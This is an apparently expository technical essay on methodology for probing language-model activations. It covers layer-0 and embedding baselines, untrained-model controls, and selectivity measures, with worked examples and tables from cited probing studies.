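| Average over the text | A trace of every token, without order | No useful word votes found |
| Last token of plain text | One token, often punctuation | Nothing about earlier words |
| Last token of a fixed chat template | The same vector every time | Nothing at all |
| BERT's opening marker, [CLS] | The same vector every time | Nothing at all |
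| The word that carries the label | That word's own vector | The word alone does not give the label away |

A researcher who probes the last template token should still plot its depth curve, but she also needs to run the same probe on the average layer-0 vector of the user's text as a second baseline. This breaks the rule about keeping the readout position fixed, because the last token's own embedding contains no information from the user's text. The average approximates what attention could copy from that text into the last position.

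### Two sentiment tests in one model

Mean pooling avoids the constant-vector problem. Leung's blog post *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment* (2026) describes two small tests that show what the resulting curves can look like. Both used Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model from Google. In the first test, a linear probe had to separate positive from negative adjectives in fixed sentence templates, with 144 prompts for training and 48 for testing. None of the test adjectives occurred in the training prompts.

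The probe scored 1.000 at layer 0 and kept that score through almost the whole model. Using different words for training and testing prevented the probe from memorizing the test words, but "glorious" has an embedding near that of "wonderful", so the probe scores it similarly. Splitting by vocabulary therefore works against a classifier that only counts words, but it barely lowers the embedding baseline.

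A perfect score on 48 prompts is less precise than "1.000" suggests. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of 48 correct answers in a row is $(1-p)^{48}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/48} \approx 0.06$$

so the data are compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%. Even that assumes 48 independent prompts, and prompts built from shared templates are not fully independent. The small dip to between 0.96 and 0.98 in the deepest layers amounts to one or two wrong answers.

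To check the probe's capacity, Leung retrained it on shuffled labels and subtracted the resulting accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels, a version of the selectivity measure. The reported difference peaked at 0.73, which looks wrong. Accuracy on the real labels cannot exceed 1.00, so the shuffled-label probe must have scored 0.27 or less. On a balanced two-way task it should score about 0.50, so the difference should be about 0.50 at most. Random guessing would get 13 or fewer of 48 items right only about once in a thousand tries.

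The likely cause is an unlucky shuffle. A random reordering of 144 balanced labels typically matches the true labels in 66 to 78 cases. If it matches in only 66, sentiment slightly predicts the opposite shuffled label. Because sentiment is the main difference between these prompts, the probe may learn this reversed relationship and then get most of the test set wrong together. Picking the layer with the highest selectivity also picks the layer where the control did worst. Averaging over many shuffles should bring the control back to about 0.50. This does not cast doubt on the layer-0 score, but the 0.73 is not evidence about Gemma.

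For the second test, Leung combined the adjective with negation. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" counted as positive, and "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative. There were 192 training prompts and 64 test prompts. The probe scored 0.500 at layer 0, then 0.59, 0.64, 0.56, 0.73, 0.88, 0.97 and 0.98 at layers 1 to 7, and 1.000 at layer 8. The model, method and final score were the same as in the first test, so the best layer's score alone would not distinguish the two results.

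### Why word votes fail on negation

The layer-0 result for the second test follows partly from the vote formula. The probe predicts "positive" when the average vote plus $b$ is above zero. Multiplying by the number of tokens doesn't change the sign, so the probe predicts "positive" exactly when the sum of $u(x) = v(x) + b$ over all tokens is above zero. The same condition applies to inputs of any length.

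Take the frame "The film was …" and let $S$ be the total of its $u$ values. Let $N$ be the value for "not". To classify all four versions correctly, the probe needs

$$S + u(\text{good}) > 0 > S + u(\text{bad})$$

$$S + N + u(\text{bad}) > 0 > S + N + u(\text{good})$$

The first line requires $u(\text{good}) > u(\text{bad})$ and the second requires the opposite, so no weights can satisfy both, however good the embeddings are or however much training data there is.

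Leung makes the same point, saying that a linear model over tokens "provably cannot represent XOR" (XOR, or exclusive or, is the pattern in which either change flips the answer and both together restore it). He adds that such a model indeed scores at chance. But the proof rules out only a perfect score. Let $S = 0$, $u(\text{good}) = 1$, $u(\text{bad}) = -1$ and $N = -2$. The totals are then

- "good": 1, correctly positive
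- "bad": −1, correctly negative
- "not good": −1, correctly negative
- "not bad": −3, wrongly negative

Word votes can therefore get three of four matched cases right. The ceiling is 75%.

The probe probably scored 0.500 because of how logistic regression learns. Swapping "good" and "bad" throughout a balanced dataset and flipping every label produces the same dataset, so training gains nothing by misclassifying "not bad" rather than "not good". It settles on weights that favour neither, which leaves the probabilities close to 50% and the accuracy at chance. An unbalanced sample, or another way of training the probe, could well bring the accuracy nearer to 75%.

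If the test set pairs every adjective with and without negation, a score between 50% and 75% (32 to 48 of the 64 prompts) could still come from word votes. The 0.73 at layer 4 is in that range, and the 0.88 at layer 5 (56 prompts) is the first score above it. The scores at layers 1 to 3 (38, 41 and 36 correct) are hard to tell from guessing, so the apparent dip at layer 3 is probably noise.

AUROC is a better measure for this design. On matched sentences of equal length, like the film reviews in the first section, adding up per-word scores cannot give an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance.

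### Reading the depth curve

When a probe's score starts at the ceiling and stays there, as in Leung's first curve, the dataset can't reveal what the model adds. Gemma may process sentiment extensively in its middle layers, but the probe already scores 1.000 at layer 0, so the score can't rise to reflect that processing. The remedy is new test data in which tallying the sentiment of individual words doesn't give the right label.

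A gradual rise is the most encouraging shape, as in Leung's second curve. By layer 8 the model has made the combination of adjective and negation linearly decodable from the average vector, which it was not at layer 0. The model may not have needed to do much to achieve this, since "not" usually comes directly before the adjective in simple templates, and the convolutional baseline of Tenney and colleagues shows how much can be recovered from immediate neighbours. Leung takes the curve to show where this probe can read the label, and does not claim that Gemma computes negation at layer 8.

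Probing curves can also rise early because many examples are easy. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) trained a series of probes on BERT, starting with layer 0 alone and adding one layer each time. Each gain therefore measures how much a new layer improves on all the layers below it. The layer 0 probe already got 89% of part-of-speech tags right. For many tasks, the largest gains came in the first seven of 24 layers. The researchers attributed this to shortcuts based on shallow statistics, which are enough for many examples, while harder ones may not be resolved until much later layers.

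"BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline" gives an example of a real change between layers. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probe on the early layers labels Toronto as a place, which is a sensible guess from the word alone. In later layers, once the probes have identified Toronto as the thing that got "smoked", the label changes to an organization, the sports team. A few such cases can be more informative than the average curve, because the word vector points to the wrong answer.

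A jump in probe accuracy at layer 1 deserves the most suspicion. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite workplace prompts in two styles. One used features more common in women's writing, such as "maybe", "we" and "isn't it?", and the other was more direct, a style more common in men's writing. A probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct told the two styles apart with accuracy of about 0.50 at layer 0, 0.962 at layer 1 and 0.988 at layer 5. Van Koevering and Field conclude that the information emerges at layer 1.

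They also say that they averaged the activations over all tokens, which is inconsistent with a score of 0.50. They counted an average of 9.0 hedging expressions in the email prompts in the first style, compared with 3.3 in the second, and 0.48 tag questions compared with 0.01. A probe on averaged layer-0 vectors can beat chance just by giving "maybe" and "perhaps" a positive weight. In the study of ambition mentioned in the first section, a probe on averaged layer-0 vectors scored 87%.

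Each prompt ended with an instruction to sign off with a man's or a woman's name, and a second probe, for the gender of that name, was also at chance at layer 0. This is weaker evidence, because a single name in a long prompt is a faint signal after averaging. Still, both results are what one would get from the last token of a chat template, though a bug in the extraction code could also produce them. Whatever the cause, the style was already in the prompt's words, so the jump in probe accuracy doesn't show where Llama recognizes it. The paper's main finding, that the two styles elicit different responses, is unaffected because it is based on the models' outputs.

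Two quick tests catch this sort of mistake. The first is to count the distinct vectors at layer 0. A constant readout gives one, whereas averaging the token vectors within each of 2,000 different prompts should give nearly 2,000. The second is to shuffle the tokens in each prompt and rerun the probe. With true mean pooling, the layer-0 score should stay the same apart from rounding.

Liu and Wu found a similar jump in BERT. They collected 200 sentences for each of four grammatical constructions and trained probes on the [CLS] marker, the subject, the verb, the object and the determiner. Every probe's accuracy rose from near chance (25%) at the first layer in their plot to above 90% at the second. They interpreted this to mean that BERT makes the construction decodable everywhere in the sentence by layer 2.

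If that first layer is layer 0, an accuracy of 25% is guaranteed for [CLS] but can't be right for the object. One of the four constructions is the Way construction, as in "He fought his way to the top", and its object is always the word "way". A probe that recognizes this word gets all 200 Way sentences right. Guessing among the other three constructions gets about 200 of the remaining 600 right, for a total of about 50%. If the first layer in the plot is instead the output of BERT's first layer, the object's own embedding still contributes to the activations there, so 25% is no more believable. An error in matching words to vectors, or in numbering the layers, seems more likely than BERT suddenly recognizing grammar.

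### How long the words remain readable

The residual stream carries the embeddings upwards, so a probe at layer 20 may still be relying on the same word votes as a probe at layer 0. How far it can do so depends on how well token information survives. Li and Subramani measured this in six languages by training linear probes to identify a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as plural or past tense. In English, accuracy on the dictionary form started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth, though large recent models kept more of it than BERT did. The figures for BERT-Base, at five points from the embeddings to the last layer, are typical of the older models:

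| Depth | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictionary form | 0.858 | 0.773 | 0.665 | 0.564 | 0.507 |
| Inflection | 0.934 | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.966 | 0.951 |

Even at the last layer, a linear probe can identify the exact input word about half the time, out of a very large number of possible words. A probe could easily do better on a label that needs only a rough grouping of words, such as positive and negative adjectives.

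The inflection row shows that inflection remains decodable at every depth, as Li and Subramani emphasize. But the probe already scored 0.934 on the embeddings, where the ending of the word is often enough to identify its inflection. BERT's layers added about four points at most, so the high scores through the rest of the model mostly reflect English spelling. Those four points still removed roughly two thirds of the remaining errors, perhaps because context settles ambiguous forms such as "cut", which can be present or past.

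*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* reports that in recent models token identity is hardest to decode around the middle of the network, becomes partly decodable again in later layers, and then becomes harder to decode near the output. A second experiment in the same paper suggests that the middle layers are still not a safe place to probe for meaning. It compared sentences such as "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building" with a paraphrase in different words and with a near-copy that uses "outside". If the activations reflected meaning, the original would be closer to the paraphrase, but the near-copy was often closer. These errors were most frequent in about the same middle layers where tokens were hardest to decode. A low score for token identity at some layer therefore does not show that wording has stopped influencing the activations there.

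Subtracting the layer-0 vector from later activations before probing would not remove all the token information, because the attention layers add new copies of it to the residual stream. Li and Subramani also trained probes on the outputs of the attention heads, which do not include the residual stream's running total. Accuracy on the dictionary form was about 0.2 to 0.4 in the middle layers, lower than the 0.6 to 0.9 in the residual stream but still far above chance for so many possible words.

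## Probing an untrained copy of the model

If a probe does better at layer 20 than at layer 0, the layers in between made the label easier to decode, but they may not have needed training to do so. Even with random weights, attention moves information about earlier words into later positions, and a probe can learn to use it. A researcher can find out how much of a score depends on pretraining by training the same probe on an untrained copy of the model, which has the same architecture and receives the same prompts. If the probe scores 0.95 on the trained model and 0.90 on the untrained copy, the 0.95 is weak evidence that the model learned anything about the labeled property.

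### Which weights to randomise

There are several ways to make such a copy, and they answer different questions.

| Copy of the model | What it keeps from training | What the trained model's lead reflects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh random weights throughout | Nothing | Everything learned, including the word vectors |
| Step-0 checkpoint | Nothing | The same, measured from the model's actual starting point |
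| Trained embeddings under random layers | The word vectors | What the layers learned |
| Trained weights, shuffled within each matrix | The sizes of the weights | How training arranged them |

The step-0 checkpoint contains the weights that the developers saved just before the first training update. It is the most faithful control, but many developers never publish one. EleutherAI's Pythia models are an exception, with 154 public checkpoints each, starting at step 0. When no step-0 checkpoint is available, the researcher has to build an untrained copy from the published configuration, and the software's default settings may give it larger or smaller starting weights than the developers used.

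Trained networks often have a few very large weights, which can make their activations much larger than those of a randomly initialized copy. Shuffling the entries of each trained weight matrix accounts for this difference in scale because it keeps the large weights but destroys the arrangement learned in training.

### Why random weights work so well

Suppose that an untrained model gives every word a random vector of length 1 with $d = 1{,}000$ entries. The dot product of two such vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{d} \approx 0.03$, so any two words are almost perpendicular and easy to tell apart. Now take 100 words, give each an arbitrary label $y_i$ of +1 or −1, and let the probe's weights be $w = \sum_i y_i e_i$, where $e_i$ is the vector of word $i$. The probe's score for word $j$ is

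$$w^\top e_j = y_j + \sum_{i \neq j} y_i\, e_i^\top e_j$$

The sum on the right acts as noise with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{99/1000} \approx 0.31$, so the score has the wrong sign for fewer than one word in a thousand. The probe has memorised a label for each of the 100 words, although the vectors carry no information about what the words mean. For any other word, only the noise remains, and the probe does no better than chance. With trained embeddings, it could often do better on such words.

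Context gets in just as easily. An untrained attention layer spreads its weight almost evenly, so it adds roughly the average of the $T$ preceding word vectors, multiplied by a random matrix that leaves them about as distinguishable as before. If the probe looks for one particular word, that word contributes $1/T$ to the score and the others contribute noise of about $1/\sqrt{Td}$. The ratio of signal to noise is

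$$\frac{1/T}{1/\sqrt{Td}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{T}}$$

The ratio is about 4.5 for a 50-word prompt, so the probe can detect a single keyword, but it falls to 0.7 for a 2,000-word prompt, where the keyword is mostly lost in the noise. A trained model's attention can still find that keyword and copy it to the last position. On long prompts, the untrained copy can therefore score near chance even when one word reveals the label, so a study still needs a text-only baseline to catch such cases.

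### Random encoders in 2018 and 2019

In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) created ten probing tasks for simple properties of sentences and applied them to three encoders, each trained in up to eight ways. Untrained encoders beat many of the trained ones on several tasks, including identifying which words a sentence contained. Conneau and colleagues took this to mean that some architectures are suited to representing sentences even before training.

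Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, examined what the probe itself was learning. They studied LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word and update a running state. Their probes had one hidden layer and predicted each word's part of speech (45 tags) or its "supertag" (1,327 tags), which also describes how the word combines with its neighbours. They trained the probes on 100%, 10% and 1% of their labelled sentences. As a baseline, they gave each word its most frequent tag in the training data. The table below shows accuracy at the first layer for one untrained network and for a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences.

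| Label | Probe's training data | Most frequent tag | Untrained | Trained | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech | All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 | 3.0 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 | 5.5 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | 20.3 |
| Supertag | All | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 | 7.6 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 13.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | 23.0 |

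When the probe was trained on all the data, the untrained network beat the most-frequent-tag baseline by 3.8 points on part-of-speech tagging and the trained network beat it by 6.8, so more than half of what context seemed to contribute required no training of the network. With 1% of the data, the untrained network did worse than the baseline, as one would expect if its probe was memorising words and had seen too few of them.

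Zhang and Bowman tested the memorisation explanation by training classifiers to identify a nearby word from the network's state at the current word. The untrained networks did better at this than every trained one. Zhang and Bowman concluded that the trained models' tagging scores reflect real syntactic features, not merely memorised neighbouring words. That seems right to me as a conclusion about trained versus untrained networks, since the trained ones tagged better while preserving less about which words were nearby.

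Which network scores higher can depend on the amount of probe training data. One autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input, scored 91.8 on parts of speech with all the data, below the untrained network's 93.7. With 1% of the data, the autoencoder scored higher, 79.5 to 74.5. Most probing datasets today have hundreds or a few thousand examples, so a researcher should compare the trained and untrained models at several training sizes.

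When probes are trained on little data, a large gap between the trained and untrained models may come mostly from better word vectors. With 1% of the data, probes on the embedding layer alone scored 89.7 for the trained language model and 79.1 for the untrained network. Probes on the trained model's first layer scored 20.3 points higher than those on the untrained first layer, but only 5.1 points higher than those on the trained word vectors, so an untrained copy can't replace the embedding baseline.

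Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, removed this ambiguity by keeping pretrained word vectors and randomising only what came after them. They built three kinds of random encoder with 4,096 outputs: a random projection of each word vector followed by pooling, a random LSTM, and an echo state network (a recurrent network with fixed random weights in which the influence of old inputs fades). They compared these with InferSent, an encoder trained on labelled sentence pairs, and SkipThought, an encoder trained for about a month to predict neighbouring sentences.

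Averaged over ten classification and similarity tasks, InferSent scored 4.7 points higher than plain averages of the 300-dimensional word vectors, but only 1.7 points higher than the best random encoder for each task. SkipThought scored 0.4 points lower than the best random encoders, but this comparison is unfair to SkipThought because it used older word vectors. Wieting and Kiela concluded that much of the power of sentence encoders comes from the word vectors.

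Their results on the probing tasks of Conneau and colleagues show where training did matter:

| Property | Averaged word vectors | Random projection | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which word the sentence contains | 87.5 | 97.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 83.7 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Whether two adjacent words were swapped | 50.0 | 49.8 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
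| Whether two clauses were swapped | 53.8 | 54.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |

Random encoders came close to the trained ones, or beat them, on tasks that could be solved from individual words. SkipThought, a trained encoder, had its clearest lead on word and clause order. But the echo state network, one of the random encoders, beat the trained InferSent at detecting swapped words, so a score above chance on word order doesn't establish that a model learned about order in training.

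Random encoders have since rivalled pretrained transformers too, on the biased edge-probing datasets that Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined.

### Keeping the comparison fair

The untrained copy needs the same width as the trained model. Wieting and Kiela explain this with a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965, on how often a linear classifier can separate points with arbitrary labels. For 1,000 points in general position and a classifier without a constant term, almost none of the possible labellings are separable in 400 dimensions, half in 500, and almost all in 600. Extra dimensions don't help if they are weighted sums of the old ones. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ and then averaging gives a linear probe nothing new, because $w^\top W\bar{e} = (W^\top w)^\top \bar{e}$ is still a weighted sum of the entries of the averaged vector $\bar{e}$. Wieting and Kiela also tried taking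 the maximum of each entry over the sentence and setting negative values to zero, which are nonlinear steps that can create new distinctions.

Small details of pooling can affect scores as much as training does. The published InferSent model included padding symbols when it pooled over words and scored 86.3 on product reviews. Wieting and Kiela's retrained version, without the padding, scored 83.4. This 2.9-point difference is larger than InferSent's average advantage over random encoders.

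The researcher should also choose the layer in the same way for the trained and untrained models. In Zhang and Bowman's untrained network, the first layer scored 3.2 points higher than the second on parts of speech. Comparing second layers would have raised the apparent benefit of training from 3.0 points to 6.4. Because the untrained network had learned nothing, the difference between its layers also suggests that some features of a depth curve come from the architecture.

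Activation scale and the probe's penalty need the same care as in comparisons between layers. One random copy is not enough if the gap between the trained and untrained models is small. Wieting and Kiela averaged over five seeds and found standard deviations of up to 1.1 points on the ten tasks, so a one-point lead over a single untrained copy could be luck.

### Number comparison before training

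He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, provide a good example of an untrained control changing a conclusion. They wanted to know whether a language model's activations contain the answer to a question before the model can express it. At many checkpoints of Pythia's training, they compared a linear probe on the final hidden state with the model's own preference between a right and a wrong answer. Chance is 0.50 for both. These are the results for Pythia-6.9B:

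| Task | Probe at step 0 | Probe after training | Model's own answers after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verb agreement, simple | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Verb agreement across a prepositional phrase | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Verb agreement, subject relative clause | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Verb agreement, object relative clause | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Who receives an object in a short story | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
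| Which of two numbers is greater | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Which of two numbers is smaller | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Whether a numerical comparison is true | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

The probe was already right 86% to 89% of the time at step 0, before Pythia had learned anything. Without the step-0 column, the last three rows would suggest that Pythia had learned which number is greater but couldn't output the answer.

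The cause is probably the way He and colleagues split the data. They drew 1,000 pairs of numbers between 2 and 99 and used each pair in both orders. They put both orders of a pair on the same side of the split, which prevents the probe from memorising pairs. But each number appeared in about 40 prompts, so nearly every number in the test set also occurred in training. The probe could learn a value $v$ for each number and predict that the first is greater when $v(\text{first}) > v(\text{second})$. Even a probe that could identify only one of the two numbers would get about 75% right by guessing that this number is the greater one whenever it is above 50.

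A word-count baseline would not have revealed this. "64 or 84" and "84 or 64" contain the same words but have opposite labels, so a probe trained on word counts gets exactly one of the two right. The untrained model's activations also depend on word order, which is enough for the probe to detect which number came first. A stricter split would test only on numbers that never occur in training, but holding out 20 of the 98 numbers would leave only about 40 of the 1,000 pairs for testing.

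He and colleagues narrowed their claim accordingly. They say that the number tasks measure a lasting gap between the probe and the model's answers, but "do not show that the model encodes the comparison". They also say that learning can't fully account for the early gap in the story task, where the probe started at 0.92. The trained model may still represent which number is greater, but this probe and dataset can't show whether it does, because the probe already scored high at step 0.

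The evidence is much stronger for tasks on which the step-0 probe scored within 0.1 of chance. By step 512 of 143,000, the probes for the first two agreement tasks had reached 0.93 and 0.95, while the model's own answers were still at chance. On the task of choosing between "himself" and "herself", however, the probe and the model's answers improved together.

They ran three companion controls:

- Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed below 0.56 on the tasks in the table.
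- Probes on the presence or counts of prompt words stayed near chance on simple agreement.
- Probes on random numbers, in a matrix the same size as the activations, also stayed near chance on simple agreement. This tests whether the classifier can succeed with inputs unrelated to the prompt.

Random numbers can't replace an untrained model as a baseline, because an untrained model's activations contain a lot of information about the prompt and random numbers contain none.

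The step-0 scores also depended on model size, so a small untrained model is a poor control for a large trained one. On agreement with a subject relative clause, the probe scored 0.73 on the untrained Pythia-6.9B but 0.56 on the untrained Pythia-1B.

### Chance scores that can mislead

A split can be flawed even when the step-0 score is at chance. In another experiment, He and colleagues probed the rows of Pythia-160M's output matrix, which has one vector per token, for 35 broad word categories such as animals. The median balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes, rose from 0.499 at step 0 to 0.874 after training. But 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant in the probe's training set, such as "Dog" for "dog". When He and colleagues kept variants on the same side of the split, the final median fell to 0.841, and one category stayed at chance throughout training.

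The step-0 control could not have revealed this leak. Before training, "dog" and "Dog" have unrelated random vectors, so memorising one doesn't help the probe with the other. The probe can exploit the overlap only after training has made the vectors similar.

An untrained model can also score at chance for reasons unrelated to the task. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) studied looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers several times. Each prompt listed the links of a random cycle through 16 nodes in shuffled order, and the model had to name the node a given number of steps from a starting node. The researchers used linear probes at the position before the answer to identify each node along the way. In one trained model with a four-layer block applied eight times, the probes could decode the first node by layer 8, the second by layer 11, the third by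 layer 15 and the fourth, which was the answer, by layer 16. In an untrained copy, accuracy was within 0.008 of chance (1/16) at every depth they probed.

The task rules out the trick that worked for number comparison, because the cycle is new in every prompt and passes through every node, which makes a fixed value for each node useless. But the control may still be uninformative. Sesodia and colleagues start the looped models with the output weights of every attention and feed-forward module at zero. If their untrained copy used that starting point, its layers added nothing, the vector before the answer was the same in every prompt, and the probe would have scored at chance on any task. Giving those weights random values would make the control informative.

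A model that was trained on the task but failed to learn it provides better evidence. Sesodia and colleagues trained an ordinary 32-layer transformer on the same data and at the same learning rate as their successful looped model. It answered only 7% to 17% of four-step questions correctly, depending on the seed. The probes never decoded any node beyond the first, and decoded that one only from layer 27 onwards. This model had trained word vectors and ordinary starting weights, so neither is enough to produce the sequence of nodes seen in the looped model.

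### Another pretrained model as the control

Researchers can rarely train a second copy of a large pretrained model that fails to learn the behaviour, but a different pretrained model is easier to obtain. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used one to study why Llama-3.3-70B sometimes asks a clarifying question instead of answering. Llama asked for clarification on 42 of 100 requests with mildly objectionable premises, such as drafting an unkind message. A probe at the last prompt token predicted these cases before Llama had written anything, with a peak balanced accuracy of 0.866.

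Some requests are more ambiguous than others, and a probe could detect that without detecting anything about Llama's decision. Jalal-Kamali therefore trained the same kind of probe, with the same labels, on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not produced any of the responses. That probe scored 0.72, so much of the larger model's score can be reached with a model that did not make the decisions. An untrained copy might not have shown this, because recognising an ambiguous request probably takes some knowledge of language.

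The remaining 14 points are harder to interpret. With 100 prompts, the standard error is about 0.03 for the higher score and 0.05 for the lower one, so the size of the margin is uncertain. The 0.866 is also the highest score from about 20 layers, though this matters less because the score stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. Jalal-Kamali acknowledges that part of the margin may come from the larger model reading the prompts in more detail, and then tests the direction with interventions.

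This control would be more convincing with a model closer to Llama in capability. DeepSeek-R1, a large model with public weights, asked for clarification on only 4 of the same 100 requests. If a probe on DeepSeek-R1 predicted Llama's clarifying questions with an accuracy of about 0.87, the signal would probably be a property of the requests that any large model represents. If the accuracy stayed near 0.72, the margin would be much less likely to come from a difference in general reading ability.

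## Scoring what the representation adds

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can overstate or understate what a layer adds. A large probe may beat the baseline because it memorised more. A probe on a layer that contributes something new may score no higher than the baseline, because the layer has lost some of the information the baseline had. Researchers have developed several measures that correct for these errors, but none corrects for all of them.

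### Random labels for every word

The control task that Hewitt and Liang introduced in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* measures how well a probe can memorise. In part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, the researcher draws one random tag for each word type, following the overall frequency of the tags, and gives it to every occurrence of that word. "Bank" might become an adverb in every sentence. She then trains the same kind of probe on the same activations with these labels and computes

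$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}$$

The random tags are unrelated to any property of English, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. It can only guess the tags of words that never occurred in training, which limits how high the control score can be.

Hewitt and Liang trained several probes on the first contextual layer of ELMo:

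| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

ELMo's vectors have 1,024 entries, so the linear probe has about 46,000 weights and the probe with 1,000 hidden units has more than a million. The extra weights raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered accuracy on the real tags and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not help these larger probes.

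The larger probe also tended to mistag "Systems" in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, an error the linear probe made less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the larger probe picked up signs of plurality and of a proper name separately and combined them itself. If so, some of its tags reflected the probe's own computation more than ELMo's representation of the word.

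### Why a leaked label passes the test

Selectivity is useful for choosing between probes on the same activations. It does not detect input leakage, because the task labels and the control labels differ in more than whether the model computed them.

Suppose the label is whether a word is angry or calm. "Furious" and "livid" have similar trained embeddings, so a probe trained on only one of them can label both correctly. Random labels may differ between the two words, so the probe has to separate two similar vectors and memorize the label for each. By Cover's theorem, a linear probe on vectors with 1,000 entries can fit arbitrary labels for at most about 2,000 words. With 10,000 words, its control accuracy will fall well short of 100%, while its accuracy on real labels may be nearly perfect. Selectivity is then high at layer 0, even though the model has not computed anything yet.

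Hewitt and Liang probed an untrained recurrent network that ran on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on the real tags with a selectivity of 20.6, compared with 26.0 for ELMo's first trained layer. Most of the selectivity could therefore be obtained without training any contextual layer.

Barez and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that high selectivity shows that "the representation genuinely encodes the target property". High selectivity supports the claim that the property is decodable without much memorising. But it does not show where in the model the property became decodable, because word vectors can encode a property just as genuinely.

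Many recent studies shuffle the labels across whole examples instead of assigning one per word type, which is an even weaker guard against leakage. In the anger example from the first section, the final punctuation mark revealed every label. Shuffling the labels makes the punctuation useless for predicting them, so the control probe scores about 50% and the real one 100%. The probe therefore gets the highest selectivity possible on a balanced two-way task, even though the leakage is total.

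Yu and colleagues shuffled the training labels but kept the real test labels. The shuffled labels have no connection to the test labels, so no probe, however large, can beat chance on average. A score well above chance would point to a fault in the pipeline. Memorising the shuffled labels does not help on the test set, so this design does not measure memorisation. Hewitt and Liang's control does measure it, because the same words recur in training and test with the same random tags.

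### What the control score depends on

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested whether control accuracy depends only on the probe by running the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. They used two ordinary probes and a prompting method, which trains a prefix of 200 vectors so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag.

| Probe | GPT-2, real tags | GPT-2, random tags | Random copy, real tags | Random copy, random tags |
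| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |
| Two-layer network | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |

Randomising the network lowered control accuracy for every method, from 74.48% to 7.66% for prompting, so control accuracy doesn't measure only what the probe can learn by itself. Selectivity and accuracy on the randomised network also disagree about which method learns more of the task by itself. Prompting had the lowest selectivity of the three methods on the trained model, at 19.80, but it also learned the least on the randomised network, where it scored 13.14% on real tags against 12.58% for always guessing the most common tag.

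Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. It measures how easily a given probe can identify the word from a given set of activations. This matters when comparing selectivity between layers. In Hewitt and Liang's study, the linear probe's selectivity rose from 26.0 at ELMo's first contextual layer to 31.4 at its second. It rose because accuracy on the random tags fell by 6.0 points while accuracy on the real tags fell by only 0.6, so the rise does not mean that the second layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggest, reasonably, that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity.

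Pimentel and colleagues object to the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most frequent tag for unknown words. They prefer to compare a representation with a simplified version of itself, such as one that keeps only the word's identity.

The choice between these two criteria may matter less than the metric used to calculate them. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that their errors are very similar if both use cross-entropy, the average negative log probability, in bits, that the probe assigns to the true labels. But in three languages, probe rankings by accuracy-based and cross-entropy-based selectivity had rank correlations of only 0.06 to 0.13, so switching from accuracy to cross-entropy may well change which probe a researcher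 picks.

Selectivity can also exceed the real score, because the control score subtracted from it can be negative. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), some probes predicted numerical properties of short word sequences. They were scored by R², which is negative when predictions are worse than always guessing the mean. No test sequence occurred in the training data, so the probes could not predict the random control values, and the control R² was negative throughout. If the real R² were 0.60 and the control R² −0.20, selectivity would be 0.80, though the probe explains only 60% of the variance.

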